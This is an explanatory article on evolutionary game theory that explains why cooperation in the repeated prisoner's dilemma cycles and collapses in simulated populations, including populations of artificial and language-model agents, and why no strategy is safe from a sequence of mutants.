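# Instability of Cooperation in Simulated Populations of Artificial Agents

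## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and how a simulated population evolves

Evolutionary game theory studies populations whose members play games with one another and multiply according to how well they score. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it in the 1970s to explain animal behaviour, but it also applies to populations that don't reproduce biologically, such as computer programs that spread because others copy the ones that do well. Much of the field concerns how cooperation can survive when it lowers an agent's own score to raise another's, and agents who don't cooperate avoid that loss.

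In computer simulations, cooperation often spreads and later collapses. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, started with populations in which everybody defected and saw cooperation arise, break down and return over thousands of generations. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, had already found such a cycle with only three strategies. To get a population of artificial agents to cooperate, one can either set up conditions that reward cooperation and leave the rest to selection, or train the agents to cooperate. The collapses are evidence against relying on selection alone, but they do not show that training is any safer.

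### The game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. Two cooperators earn R each, and two defectors earn P each. If only one cooperates, the cooperator earns S and the defector earns T. The payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S, so each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but two defectors earn less than two cooperators. Most authors also require 2R > T + S, so that two players can't earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by both cooperating.

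The donation game is a simpler version of the prisoner's dilemma. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* (LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) describes it as the most basic model of reciprocity. A cooperator pays a cost c and the partner receives a larger benefit b, so R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. Setting b = 3 and c = 1, and adding 1 to every payoff to avoid negative numbers, gives R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1. García and van Veelen used these values, and so do the examples below.

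Players have no reason to cooperate if they play the game only once. Repeating the game gives them a reason, provided they do not know which round is the last. If they knew, they would defect in that round, since no one could retaliate afterwards. The same reasoning would then apply to the round before it, and so on back to the start. Modellers therefore end the game at random. After each round, another follows with continuation probability δ, so the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), or four when δ = 0.75.

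### The strategies

A strategy for the repeated game prescribes a move after every possible history. A memory-one strategy depends only on the last round, so four numbers describe it: the probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of that round. In the table, the first letter of each outcome is the player's own move (C for cooperate, D for defect) and the second is the partner's.

| Strategy | CC | CD | DC | DD |
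|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate (ALLC) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect (ALLD) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) | 1 | 1 − c/b | 1 | 1 − c/b |
| Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The opening move needs its own number when games are short; all of these strategies except ALLD open with cooperation. After that, TFT copies its partner's previous move. It became famous by winning both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the 1980s, the first with 14 entries and the second with 63. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) ran the surviving code of the larger tournament 25,000 times in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. TFT came first in 63% of the runs, and they found that the original field had been especially favourable to it.

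GTFT and WSLS both repair a weakness that TFT shows when players make mistakes. If one of two TFT players defects by accident, the partner retaliates in the next round, just as the first player returns to cooperating. The first player then retaliates in turn, and the two keep alternating until another accident stops them. GTFT breaks the chain by sometimes forgiving a defection. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) gives the value in the table, which is the highest rate of forgiveness at which defecting earns no more than cooperating. In a very long game, a permanent defector collects b from GTFT in a fraction 1 − c/b of the rounds, an average of b − c per round, which is what a cooperator earns. With b = 3 and c = 1, GTFT forgives two defections in three.

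WSLS repeats its last move after a payoff of R or T and switches after P or S. If one of two WSLS players defects by accident, that player earns T and defects again, while the other earns S and switches to defection. Both then earn P and switch, so cooperation resumes two rounds after the error. WSLS does badly against ALLD because it cooperates every other round and ALLD exploits it each time. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) reported that WSLS was unexpectedly successful in simulations with mutation and selection.

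The payoffs for three of the strategies are easy to work out by hand. The next table shows the row strategy's average payoff from one whole encounter with the column strategy, at δ = 0.75 and without mistakes.

| | against ALLC | against TFT | against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| TFT | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| ALLD | 16 | 7 | 4 |

For example, ALLD earns 4 against TFT in the first round and 1 in each later round, of which there are three on average, for a total of 7. When two TFT players meet, each earns 3 per round, or 12 over four rounds.

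### One generation of a simulation

García and van Veelen's program uses such payoffs to simulate evolution. It holds a list of, say, 512 strategies. In each generation it pairs them at random, and every pair plays until the game ends at random. The program then fills the 512 places in the next generation one at a time. For each place it draws a parent from the old generation, choosing each player with probability equal to that player's payoff divided by the sum of all payoffs. A player who earned 12 in a population that averaged 8 will have one and a half offspring on average, but may by chance have four or none. Each new player then mutates with a small probability. At the rate they used, one in 10,000, a population of 512 produces a mutant about once in twenty generations.

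Biologists know this scheme as the Wright–Fisher process. The Moran process works in smaller steps: one individual, picked with a probability that rises with its payoff, leaves a copy of itself, and the copy takes the place of an individual picked at random. Both processes suit inheritance. For agents who learn by watching others, modellers often prefer pairwise comparison, which Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, put into a form that covers everything from pure chance to strict imitation. An agent f looks at a randomly chosen role model r and adopts its strategy with probability

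p = 1 / (1 + e^(w(π_f − π_r))),

where π_f and π_r are the two payoffs and w is the intensity of selection. At w = 0 the agent tosses a coin. At w = 1 it copies a role model who earned one unit more with a probability of 73%, and one who earned one unit less with a probability of 27%. For very large w it always copies the more successful of the two. Agents therefore do sometimes take up a worse strategy, and more often when selection is weak.

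### Infinite and finite populations

If the population is so large that luck averages out, a differential equation can replace the program. It is the replicator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − ⟨π⟩).

Here xᵢ is the share of strategy i in the population, πᵢ is its average payoff, and ⟨π⟩ is the average payoff across the population. A strategy's share grows when it earns more than the population average and shrinks when it earns less.

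Under this equation, the payoff table gives a different result for each of three pairs of strategies. In a population of ALLC and ALLD where x is the share of ALLC, ALLC earns 12x and ALLD earns 12x + 4, so ALLD is always ahead by 4 and takes over from any starting mixture. In a population of TFT and ALLD where x is the share of TFT, TFT earns 3 + 9x and ALLD earns 4 + 3x. The two are level at x = 1/6, so TFT wins if it starts above that share and loses to ALLD if it starts below. TFT and ALLC both earn 12 against themselves and each other, so the equation predicts no change, and a population that starts with 30% ALLC stays at 30%.

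In a real simulation that last prediction fails. Parents are drawn by lot, so the share of ALLC rises a little in one generation and falls a little in the next, with no payoff difference to push it back. This is neutral drift, and without new mutations it ends only when one of the two strategies has disappeared. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, derive the probability that a single mutant ends up taking over a population of N, which population geneticists call fixation. Let γⱼ be the probability that the number of mutants falls from j to j − 1 in one step, divided by the probability that it rises to j + 1. For processes that replace one individual at a time, the probability of fixation is

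ρ = 1 / (1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + γ₁γ₂γ₃ + …),

where the sum continues up to the product of all N − 1 ratios. If the mutant earns exactly what the residents earn, every ratio is 1 and ρ = 1/N.

In a finite population of N players, selection favours a mutant if its chance of fixation exceeds 1/N, the chance for a neutral mutant. The advantage can be slight. In one of Baek and colleagues' examples, with 100 players, weak selection and a very long game, a lone TFT player among defectors takes over with a probability of 0.013, against 0.010 for a neutral mutant. TFT still dies out in almost 99 attempts out of 100. What a finite population does next therefore depends partly on which mutants appear and which of them happen to spread, so a simulation has to run for a long time before its averages mean much.

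### Nash equilibrium and evolutionary stability

Two definitions say when a population is safe from newcomers. A strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no other strategy earns more against it than it earns against itself. An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) has to pass a further test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) states as follows. Write π(A | B) for what A earns against B. Then σ is an ESS if, for every other strategy μ, either

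- π(σ | σ) > π(μ | σ), or
- π(σ | σ) = π(μ | σ) and π(σ | μ) > π(μ | μ).

A strategy is an ESS if every mutant either does worse against the residents than the residents do against each other, or does equally well against them but worse against its own kind than the residents do against it. In a large population playing an ESS, any mutant that is rare enough therefore declines. A Nash equilibrium does not guarantee this, because it allows mutants that do equally well against the residents.

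In the payoff table, ALLC is not a Nash equilibrium, because ALLD earns 16 against it and ALLC earns only 12. TFT is a Nash equilibrium, because no strategy in the table earns more than 12 against it. But TFT is not an ESS, because ALLC also earns 12 against TFT and the two do equally well against ALLC. ALLD is both a Nash equilibrium and an ESS, at least as long as these three are the only strategies. If a fourth strategy that defects first and then copies its partner is added, ALLD is no longer an ESS, because the two strategies earn 4 against each other and against themselves. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, warn that modellers who pick a few strategies by hand can misjudge the conditions for cooperation for a similar reason, since even a strategy that stays rare may allow a population to move into or out of defection.

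### Selected and trained cooperation

All the cooperation described so far is payoff-selected, meaning that it spread only because of its effect on the agent's own payoff. Cooperation is directly trained when a designer rewards, rates or demonstrates cooperation itself, whether or not it earns the agent anything. The distinction concerns how agents came to cooperate, and two agents with different histories may play exactly the same moves. García and Traulsen make a related distinction between the "emergence problem", how cooperation arises among selfish agents that all learn in the same way, and the "design problem", how to build an agent that can cooperate with agents unlike itself. The two distinctions differ because a carefully designed agent may still learn only from its own reward, in which case its cooperation is payoff-selected.

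The origin is likely to matter, partly because selection by payoff preserves only traits that affect payoff. A tit-for-tat (TFT) player among cooperators never needs to retaliate, so its readiness to retaliate doesn't affect its payoff and can disappear. A designer could test for that readiness by introducing a defector, and could reward retaliation.

Selection can also reduce a trait that nobody set out to remove. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) studied arithmetic rather than cooperation in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They put twenty language-model agents into a market, removed those that went bankrupt and replaced them with agents given altered copies of profitable agents' instructions. In one version of the market, every answer earned the same fee, right or wrong, and agents paid for each token (a short piece of text) they produced. Accuracy fell from 37% to 10%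 in 25 rounds. The rules did not penalise correct answers, but working out a problem takes text, which cost money. Accuracy did not fall in this way when the experimenters replaced agents at random. The agents were not told how the market paid, so strategic behaviour cannot explain the result. If cooperation is also tied to something that costs an agent money, training agents to cooperate beforehand may not preserve cooperation in such a market.

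### Four kinds of robustness

The robustness of cooperation depends on the kind of disturbance, and drift is the hardest kind to detect. When unconditional cooperators (ALLC) replace tit-for-tat players (TFT) by chance, every move in every game remains cooperative and average payoffs stay the same. An observer who recorded only behaviour would not notice that the population had lost its defence against defectors.

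Whether exploiters can invade a population depends on their payoffs. One ALLD player among ALLC players earns 16 while they earn 12, so its descendants multiply. It earns only 7 among TFT players, and its descendants do not multiply there. Language models can also displace one another this way. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of language models in social dilemmas, includes a test in which a model's share of the population depends on its earnings. It reports that the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, disappeared and everyone's payoffs fell.

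Cooperation can also fail without a newcomer or drift if the game changes. In the example, TFT resists invasion by ALLD only if δ is at least c/b, which is one third. If δ falls to 0.25, two TFT players each earn 4 per encounter, while a defector who meets a TFT player earns about 4.3. Encounters are then too short for the defector's losses from retaliation to exceed its gain from the first exploitation.

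Finally, further selection or training on an agent's own payoff can change the cooperators. An agent that enters the population as a cooperator may learn to defect if it keeps learning from its payoffs, and the outcome depends heavily on which agents it learns with. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents that trained against a single other learner ended in mutual defection, while agents that trained with a mixed pool of opponents came to cooperate.

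If a developer no longer updates a language model, its weights cannot change in this last way, and its dispositions do not drift either. It can go on cooperating with everyone it meets, including exploiters. But if its operators keep whichever agents earn the most, they may replace it with one that defects.

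## How tit-for-tat gives way to unconditional cooperation and then to defection

Three strategies are enough to produce a full cycle of cooperation and collapse. Tit-for-tat (TFT) spreads first in a population of defectors (ALLD). Unconditional cooperation (ALLC) then replaces tit-for-tat, and defectors in turn replace the unconditional cooperators. The table shows what the row strategy earns per round against the column strategy when R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1 and δ = 0.75. Each value is the payoff for a whole encounter divided by four, the expected number of rounds.

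| | against ALLC | against TFT | against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| TFT | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| ALLD | 4 | 1.75 | 1 |

### From defection to tit-for-tat

A single TFT player among defectors averages 0.75, because it cooperates in the first round, gets nothing, and defects from then on. The defectors earn 1 from each other, so selection works against the first few TFT players. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, describe the common view that several cooperators have to appear at once to overcome this "invasion barrier".

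The barrier is low in this example because TFT does better than defection once its share exceeds 1/6. In a population of 20, five TFT players are enough, and one mutant's descendants can reach that number by chance. If the players copy each other by pairwise comparison with w = 1, a lone TFT player takes over from 19 defectors with a probability of 6.2%, compared with 5% for a neutral mutant. TFT's advantage at higher numbers more than makes up for its initial disadvantage.

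ALLC has no comparable chance, because ALLD scores higher whatever their shares of the population. A single ALLC player would replace 19 defectors about twice in ten billion attempts. With these three strategies, cooperation returns only through agents that retaliate.

### From tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation

Once everybody plays TFT, nobody defects. An ALLC mutant then earns 3 like everyone else, and ALLC's share drifts at random. Defectors can invade as soon as that share exceeds 5/9, so ALLC can put cooperation at risk without taking over the whole population. If the population changes by one player at a time, the probability that a neutral mutant's descendants ever number k is 1/k. In a population of 900, they reach the threshold of 500 with probability 1/500 and replace TFT with probability 1/900. Each mutant's chance is smaller in a larger population, but a larger population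 also produces more mutants.

Many modellers subtract a small complexity penalty from TFT's payoff because a TFT player has to notice and remember what its partner did. This makes ALLC spread faster. ALLC then earns strictly more than TFT when there are no defectors, so selection itself removes TFT. A few defectors can prevent this, since TFT earns 0.75 more than ALLC from each defector it meets. With a penalty of 0.05 per round, ALLC does better than TFT only while defectors make up less than 1/15 of the population. TFT is therefore most likely to disappear when defection has been rare for a long time.

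Mistakes also favour ALLC. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, studied infinitely long games in which each player has a small probability of making the wrong move in every round. After one mistake, two TFT players take turns defecting until another mistake leads them to mutual defection or back to cooperation. In the long run they spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four outcomes and average (R + S + T + P)/4, which is 2 with the payoffs used here. ALLC keeps cooperating after a mistake and earns about 3 from a TFT partner.

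A gap this large requires a very long game. If encounters last four rounds on average and players err 1% of the time, most encounters end before anyone makes a mistake. ALLC's lead over TFT in a population of TFT players is then only about 0.04 per round. Selection still acts on this lead in every generation, whereas drift can go in either direction.

### From unconditional cooperation to defection

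Let z be the share of ALLC in a population that otherwise plays TFT. A rare defector earns 4 against ALLC and 1.75 against TFT, or 1.75 + 2.25z on average, while everybody else earns 3. The defector earns more than the others when z is greater than 5/9. Below that share, TFT players protect ALLC players as well as themselves, because a defector meets too few ALLC players to make up for its low payoff against TFT.

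Under the same copying rule as before, a single defector has a 69% chance of taking over a population with 19 ALLC players, but about a 1 in 48,000 chance if the other 19 play TFT.

TFT can survive an invasion by defectors. Defectors harm ALLC more than TFT, so ALLC declines faster. If enough TFT players remain when ALLC is nearly gone, the defectors run out of partners to exploit and TFT recovers. Defectors take over the whole population when TFT is already rare at the time they invade, which is more likely the longer the population has been drifting towards ALLC.

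### How much of the time the population cooperates

The same probabilities can be used to calculate how a small population divides its time among the three states if mutations are so rare that each mutant takes over or dies out before the next one appears. Assuming a mutant is equally likely to play either of the two missing strategies, the population of 20 spends about 55% of its time on TFT, 41% on ALLD and 4% on ALLC. ALLC's share is small because defectors replace it easily. TFT and ALLD last longer because most mutants that could replace them die out.

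In their 2005 paper, Imhof and colleagues found a more extreme result, in which populations went round the cycle but their average composition over time could be entirely TFT. They simulated finite populations in which each strategy mutated into the other two at the same rate, and they subtracted a complexity cost from TFT's payoff. The players met for ten rounds, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.1. ALLD is the only strict Nash equilibrium of this game, because it is the only strategy that earns more against itself than any other strategy earns against it. TFT is not a Nash equilibrium, because ALLC does equally well against it and has no complexity cost. The standard theory of infinitely large populations would therefore predict defection instead.

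The payoffs help to explain this. Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*, analysed the same model with a complexity cost of 0.8 per encounter, at which TFT overtakes ALLD once it makes up about 10% of the population. ALLC has only a small advantage over TFT, since it earns 30 from a TFT partner and TFT earns 29.2. A population can therefore leave defection quickly but lose its retaliators slowly. ALLD is a strict equilibrium, so a very small group of mutants will do worse than the defectors. The average depends more on how often chance produces a large enough group, which the strictness of the equilibrium does not determine.

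The result depends on the model's details. With 100 players instead of 20, the population in the worked example spends about two thirds of its time on ALLD, because TFT mutants are less likely to get past the barrier by chance. Mistakes can shift the average further. In their 2007 paper, Imhof and colleagues considered large populations with rare mutations and a low error rate. The population settled on TFT when only ALLD and TFT were present, but entirely on ALLD when ALLC was added.

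Their proof shows that as the population grows, the chance that an ALLC mutant replaces TFT stays above some fixed value, as does the chance that an ALLD mutant replaces ALLC, while the chance that any mutant replaces ALLD shrinks exponentially. A large enough population therefore still goes from TFT to ALLC to ALLD, but it spends almost all its time at ALLD. The outcome can change again if win-stay, lose-shift is available. The 2005 result shows that selection can keep a population cooperative most of the time, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

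### Cycles without chance, and chaos

Chance affects every step described so far, but an infinite population can also cycle. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Toupo, Rand and Strogatz, 2014) added mutation to the replicator equation for ALLD, TFT and ALLC. It assumed infinitely long games without mistakes and set T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

If TFT has no complexity cost and there are no mutations, nearly every starting mixture in the model ends with TFT and ALLC side by side and no defectors. With any complexity cost, however small, ALLC gradually replaces TFT, and then ALLD takes over and stays. Adding mutation can prevent this by producing a limit cycle, a loop that the population's composition approaches and then repeats indefinitely. A theorem rules out limit cycles in the three-strategy replicator equation without mutation, whatever the payoffs.

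Toupo and colleagues tested each of the six possible mutations from one strategy to another separately. They found limit cycles in all six cases, even with arbitrarily small mutation rates and reductions in the payoff to tit-for-tat (TFT). The cycles always ran from unconditional defection (ALLD) to TFT to unconditional cooperation (ALLC) and back. In one example where the mutation did not produce TFT, 8% of the offspring of ALLD players became ALLC players, and TFT's payoff was reduced by 0.04. ALLD was nearly absent for most of that cycle and appeared only in brief spikes. The researchers conjecture that any pattern of mutation can produce such cycles, but they have not proved it.

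A population whose parameters allow a cycle may not enter it. In some of the cases Toupo and colleagues examined, the cycle exists alongside a stable state of almost complete defection, and the starting mix of strategies determines which one the population reaches. Two populations with the same rules can therefore differ greatly and permanently in how much they cooperate.

Finite populations cycle under a wider range of conditions than infinite ones. Bladon and colleagues chose mutation rates at which an infinite population spirals in to a fixed mixture of the three strategies. Their simulated populations of 10,000 kept oscillating under all four copying rules they tested, because random fluctuations kept pushing them away from the mixture and they circled it on the way back. The swings shrink only with the square root of the population size, so a population a hundred times as large still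 has swings a tenth as wide. The researchers point out that somebody who watched for much less than one period could see cooperation dominate throughout, so a short simulation might wrongly suggest that cooperation is stable.

The cycle does not require reproduction either. *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (Galla, 2011) models two players who choose among ALLD, TFT and ALLC and learn from experience. Each player keeps a running score for every strategy, adds what that strategy would have earned against the partner's latest choices, and picks strategies with high scores more often. If the players weigh all past experience equally and observe each other perfectly, they end up defecting. Gradually forgetting old observations has much the same effect as mutation and can sustain cooperation. When players who forgot also updated their scores after only ten observations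 at a time, errors in judging the partner kept them cycling between cooperation and defection.

With more strategies, the pattern can become irregular. Nowak and Sigmund (1989), in *Oscillations in the evolution of reciprocity*, had already found highly complex and unpredictable dynamics in populations of strategies that cooperate with fixed probabilities. *Chaos and unpredictability in evolution of cooperation in continuous time* (2017) adds win-stay, lose-shift to the three strategies of the cycle and allows for mistakes and mutation. As the ratio of the cost of cooperation to its benefit varies, the dynamics become chaotic. Tiny differences in the starting mixture then grow until the date of a distant collapse cannot be predicted, even though no chance is involved. Three strategies cannot produce chaos in such equations because their shares add up to one, which leaves only two quantities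 free to vary, and chaos in continuous time needs at least three.

### Does the choice of three strategies produce the result?

García and Traulsen object that limiting the strategies to ALLD, TFT and ALLC favours cooperation, because two of the three, TFT and ALLC, cooperate with cooperators. If payoffs had no influence, mutation would give each strategy a third of the population on average, so two thirds of the players would use a cooperative strategy. Much of this bias remains under weak selection. García and Traulsen consider it a problem for using the 2005 model to explain why cooperation evolved, although they call the model a nice illustration of the cycles.

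The set of three strategies is also incomplete. TFT responds to the partner's last move, so a fair comparison should include every strategy that can do so. Each such strategy specifies an opening move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection, so there are eight deterministic strategies. García and Traulsen simulated populations of 20 players with R = 3, S = 0, P = 1, T = 4, a selection intensity of 1 and one mutation per thousand copies, and varied the continuation probability δ. They also varied the population size with δ fixed at 0.9. Simulations with only the three strategies overestimated cooperation, but adding the others had a "modest but noticeable" effect, and cooperation based on reciprocity still evolved.

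One of the additional strategies, which few modellers would think to include, cooperates once and then always defects. García and Traulsen found that it can be about as common as ALLD. The worked example suggests why. Like ALLD, this strategy can invade a mixture of TFT and ALLC when ALLC's share exceeds 5/9, because it differs from ALLD only in starting to exploit its partners one round later. Cooperators therefore face more kinds of exploiter than the three-strategy model contains. Under very strong selection, however, TFT and ALLD were again the most common strategies.

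The choice of strategies can matter much more in other games. García and Traulsen discuss a public goods game in which players can pay into a common pool, keep their money or stay out of the game, and may also pay to punish others. In the original model, only contributors can punish, and they can punish only defectors. This leaves four strategies, and contributors who punish become the most common. If everyone can punish everyone, there are 24 strategies and cooperation collapses. If players who stay out can neither punish nor be punished, there are nine strategies and contributors who punish are again the most common. The result therefore depends on who can punish whom, which a model with only the first four strategies would not show.

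In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the order in which strategies replace one another is more robust than the amount of cooperation. Baek and colleagues studied very long games, in which the opening move hardly matters, so four strategies covered every definite response to the partner's last move. These were unconditional defection, TFT, ALLC, and a rule of cooperating only with partners who have just defected. With 100 players, they found the same steps. In a population of defectors, only TFT had an advantage over a neutral mutant. ALLC could then easily invade TFT because it copes better with mistakes, and either defectors or players of the fourth strategy could undermine ALLC.

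Drift can also leave cooperation unprotected in quite different models. García and Traulsen describe one in which 50 agents decide whom to help by reputation. Cooperation is high if all agents judge reputations by one well-chosen norm. But if norms evolve along with behaviour, giving 64 combinations of the two, agents with different norms may act the same way and earn the same payoff. The norms then drift, and cooperation collapses. Starting with a better strategy than TFT would not solve the problem, since García and van Veelen proved that no strategy for the repeated game is safe from every sequence of mutants.

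## Why no strategy in the repeated game is safe from a sequence of mutants

### The missing evolutionarily stable strategy

Suppose that nobody makes mistakes and that everyone in a population plays the same deterministic strategy. Every encounter then follows the same sequence of moves until chance ends it. The strategy also contains instructions for situations that never arise in this sequence. For example, when everyone plays tit-for-tat (TFT), everyone cooperates, so the instruction to retaliate is never used. A mutant that differs from the residents only in an unused instruction makes the same moves as they do against both residents and other mutants, so it earns the same payoffs. An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) would have to earn strictly more than the mutant against either residents or mutants. The repeated prisoner's dilemma therefore has no deterministic ESS. *In and out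 of equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) credits this result to Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein, who published it in 1984.

An unused instruction can matter once a third strategy is present. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) took this into account in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games* gives their stability condition: if a mutant does as well against the residents as they do among themselves, it must not earn more than the residents do against any third strategy.

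Tit-for-tat (TFT) is not safe from a sequence of mutants. Unconditional cooperation (ALLC) does as well as TFT among TFT players but better against suspicious tit-for-tat (STFT), which defects in the first round and then copies its partner. With R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1 and δ = 0.75, ALLC earns 9 against STFT because the two cooperate from the second round on. TFT earns only about 6.9 because it copies the opening defection, and the two then take turns defecting.

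No other deterministic strategy is safe either if encounters are long enough. One can always construct a third strategy that creates a situation in which the resident and the mutant make different moves. It then cooperates forever with a partner that makes the mutant's move and defects forever against one that makes the resident's. Jeffrey Lorberbaum extended the result in 1994 to strategies that choose their moves at random.

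### Neutral stability and robustness against indirect invasion

With no ESS to be had, theorists turned to weaker kinds of stability. To define them, compare each possible mutant μ with the residents' strategy σ, where π(A | B) is again what A earns against B:

- μ is worse than σ if π(μ | σ) < π(σ | σ), or if these are equal and π(μ | μ) < π(σ | μ).
- μ is neutral if π(μ | σ) = π(σ | σ) and π(μ | μ) = π(σ | μ).
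- μ is better than σ if π(μ | σ) > π(σ | σ), or if these are equal and π(μ | μ) > π(σ | μ).

An ESS has only worse mutants, while a neutrally stable strategy may also have neutral ones. Because a neutral mutant can allow others to invade, *Robustness against indirect invasions* (van Veelen, 2012) defines a strategy as robust if it is neutrally stable and no chain of neutral mutants leads to a better one. In such a chain, μ₁ is neutral in a population of σ, μ₂ is neutral in a population of μ₁, and so on, until some μₙ is better than μₙ₋₁. A population that plays a robust strategy can drift among that strategy and its neutral relatives, but selection keeps it within that group.

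TFT is neutrally stable in the example. A strategy can earn at most 12 against it, and only by cooperating in every round. A mutant that does so also gives TFT 12. It cannot earn more than 12 against its own copy, because two copies make the same moves and get R or P in each round. But TFT is not robust, because ALLC is neutral among TFT players and unconditional defection (ALLD) beats ALLC.

Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak showed in 1995 that the repeated prisoner's dilemma has infinitely many neutrally stable strategies, with levels of cooperation from none to complete, so neutral stability rules out very little. García and van Veelen proved in *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016) that no strategy is robust against indirect invasions if the continuation probability is large enough, because every equilibrium then has a neutral mutant that can give a second mutant an advantage.

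### How cooperation loses its threat

The path from TFT through ALLC to ALLD is one case of a general pattern. Cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the residents threaten to punish defectors. A mutant can make the same moves that the residents make among themselves but ignore what its partner does, so it never punishes defection. It earns the same payoff as the residents and can drift into the population. Once it is common enough, ALLD can invade.

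The method also works against a strategy that remembers a thousand rounds, or one that cooperates only in prime-numbered rounds and punishes anyone who deviates from that schedule. In the second case, the mutant follows the same schedule but never punishes deviations.

### How defection gives way

Defectors never meet a cooperator, so they never use their instruction for replying to one. An STFT mutant would answer cooperation with cooperation, but among defectors it defects in every round and earns the same as they do. It can therefore spread by drift, and a strategy that opens with cooperation can then invade. García and van Veelen give the example of cooperate-tit-for-tat (CTFT), which cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner. The table shows what the row strategy earns from a whole encounter with the column strategy.

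| | against ALLD | against STFT | against CTFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 4 | 4 | 9.25 |
| STFT | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| CTFT | 2.25 | 9 | 12 |

If STFT has a share s of the population and CTFT is rare, CTFT earns 2.25 + 6.75s while everyone else earns 4, so CTFT spreads once s exceeds about 26%. That threshold is less than half the 56% share that ALLC must reach before defectors can invade a population of TFT players. STFT never earns less than ALLD and earns more against CTFT, so ALLD disappears. Without chance events or further mutants, the population would settle at five CTFT players for every STFT player and average 11.5 per encounter, close to the 12 earned under full cooperation.

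### Testing the theory in simulations

García and van Veelen tested the theory on players whose strategies were finite automata. A finite automaton is a list of states, each with a move and two transitions, one for when the partner cooperates and one for when the partner defects. ALLD needs one state and TFT needs two. Every player began as ALLD. A mutation could add a state, delete one, change the move in a state or redirect a transition, and a series of mutations could turn any automaton into any other. The number of states had no upper limit, but the researchers balanced additions against deletions because ever larger automata would have slowed the program down.

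They ran populations of 512 and 1,024 at δ = 0.75. The cycles of cooperation and defection were smoother in the larger one.

To find out whether a common strategy was a Nash equilibrium, the researchers could not try out infinitely many opponents. They calculated the best that any opponent could do against it. Let m(i) be the strategy's move in state i, and s(i, a) the state it enters next if the opponent plays a. The most an opponent can still expect to earn when the strategy is in state i is

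V(i) = max over a of [π(a, m(i)) + δV(s(i, a))],

where π(a, m(i)) is the opponent's payoff in the current round. The program starts with every V(i) at zero and applies the formula repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most δ, so the values converge. In TFT's case, an opponent can expect 12 when TFT is about to cooperate and 9 when TFT is about to defect. Defecting against a TFT player who is about to cooperate is worth 4 + 0.75 × 9 = 10.75. That is less than 12, so TFT is a Nash equilibrium. The researchers found that large populations spent almost all their time at Nash equilibria, even though the method can only check populations dominated by a single strategy.

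The researchers also needed a rule for when a population had left an equilibrium, since new mutants appear all the time and most soon die out. They described each population by the smallest set of strategies that made up at least 90% of it, so 65% A, 30% B and 5% C counted as a mixture of A and B. With a much higher threshold, every short-lived mutant would have looked like a transition, while a much lower one would have made stable mixtures look like single strategies. They counted an exit from an equilibrium as an indirect invasion if one or more neutral mutants spread and then a better one did. If a worse mutant spread by luck, they put the exit in a separate category.

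In their 2016 study, indirect invasions made up more than 80% of the transitions in populations above 500, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000. Larger populations fit the theory better because a mutant that does worse than the residents is less likely to spread by chance in them. The figures are strong evidence about how these populations leave an equilibrium, but as shares of the exits, they don't measure how often exits happen.

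The average level of cooperation is less settled. In a working paper, van Veelen and Garcia (2010) expected such populations to be somewhat reciprocal and reasonably cooperative on average. *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (2012), which they wrote with David Rand and Martin Nowak, reported that defection was substantially more frequent than cooperation. One likely reason is that the mutants needed for cooperation to collapse arise more easily than those needed for it to recover. Redirecting a single transition turns TFT into ALLC, whereas a one-state ALLD automaton has to gain a state to become STFT.

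### Can a clever strategy escape?

García and van Veelen conclude that the collapse of cooperation is unavoidable under evolutionary learning, however smart the strategies are. Their theorem covers every deterministic rule that assigns a move to each history, including rules that no computer could calculate. They expect it to hold for any particular kind of machine too, because the strategies a machine can play are a subset of these rules.

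The conclusion holds for a subset of strategies only if mutants without the threat of retaliation can arise. In a population restricted to TFT and ALLD, for example, TFT is an ESS because the mutant that would undermine it cannot appear. Among freely mutating programs, mutants without the threat can usually arise, since a program loses a reaction more easily than it gains one, and García and van Veelen assume a reasonable scheme of mutations. But a designer who controlled which variants could enter a population might be able to keep the threat intact.

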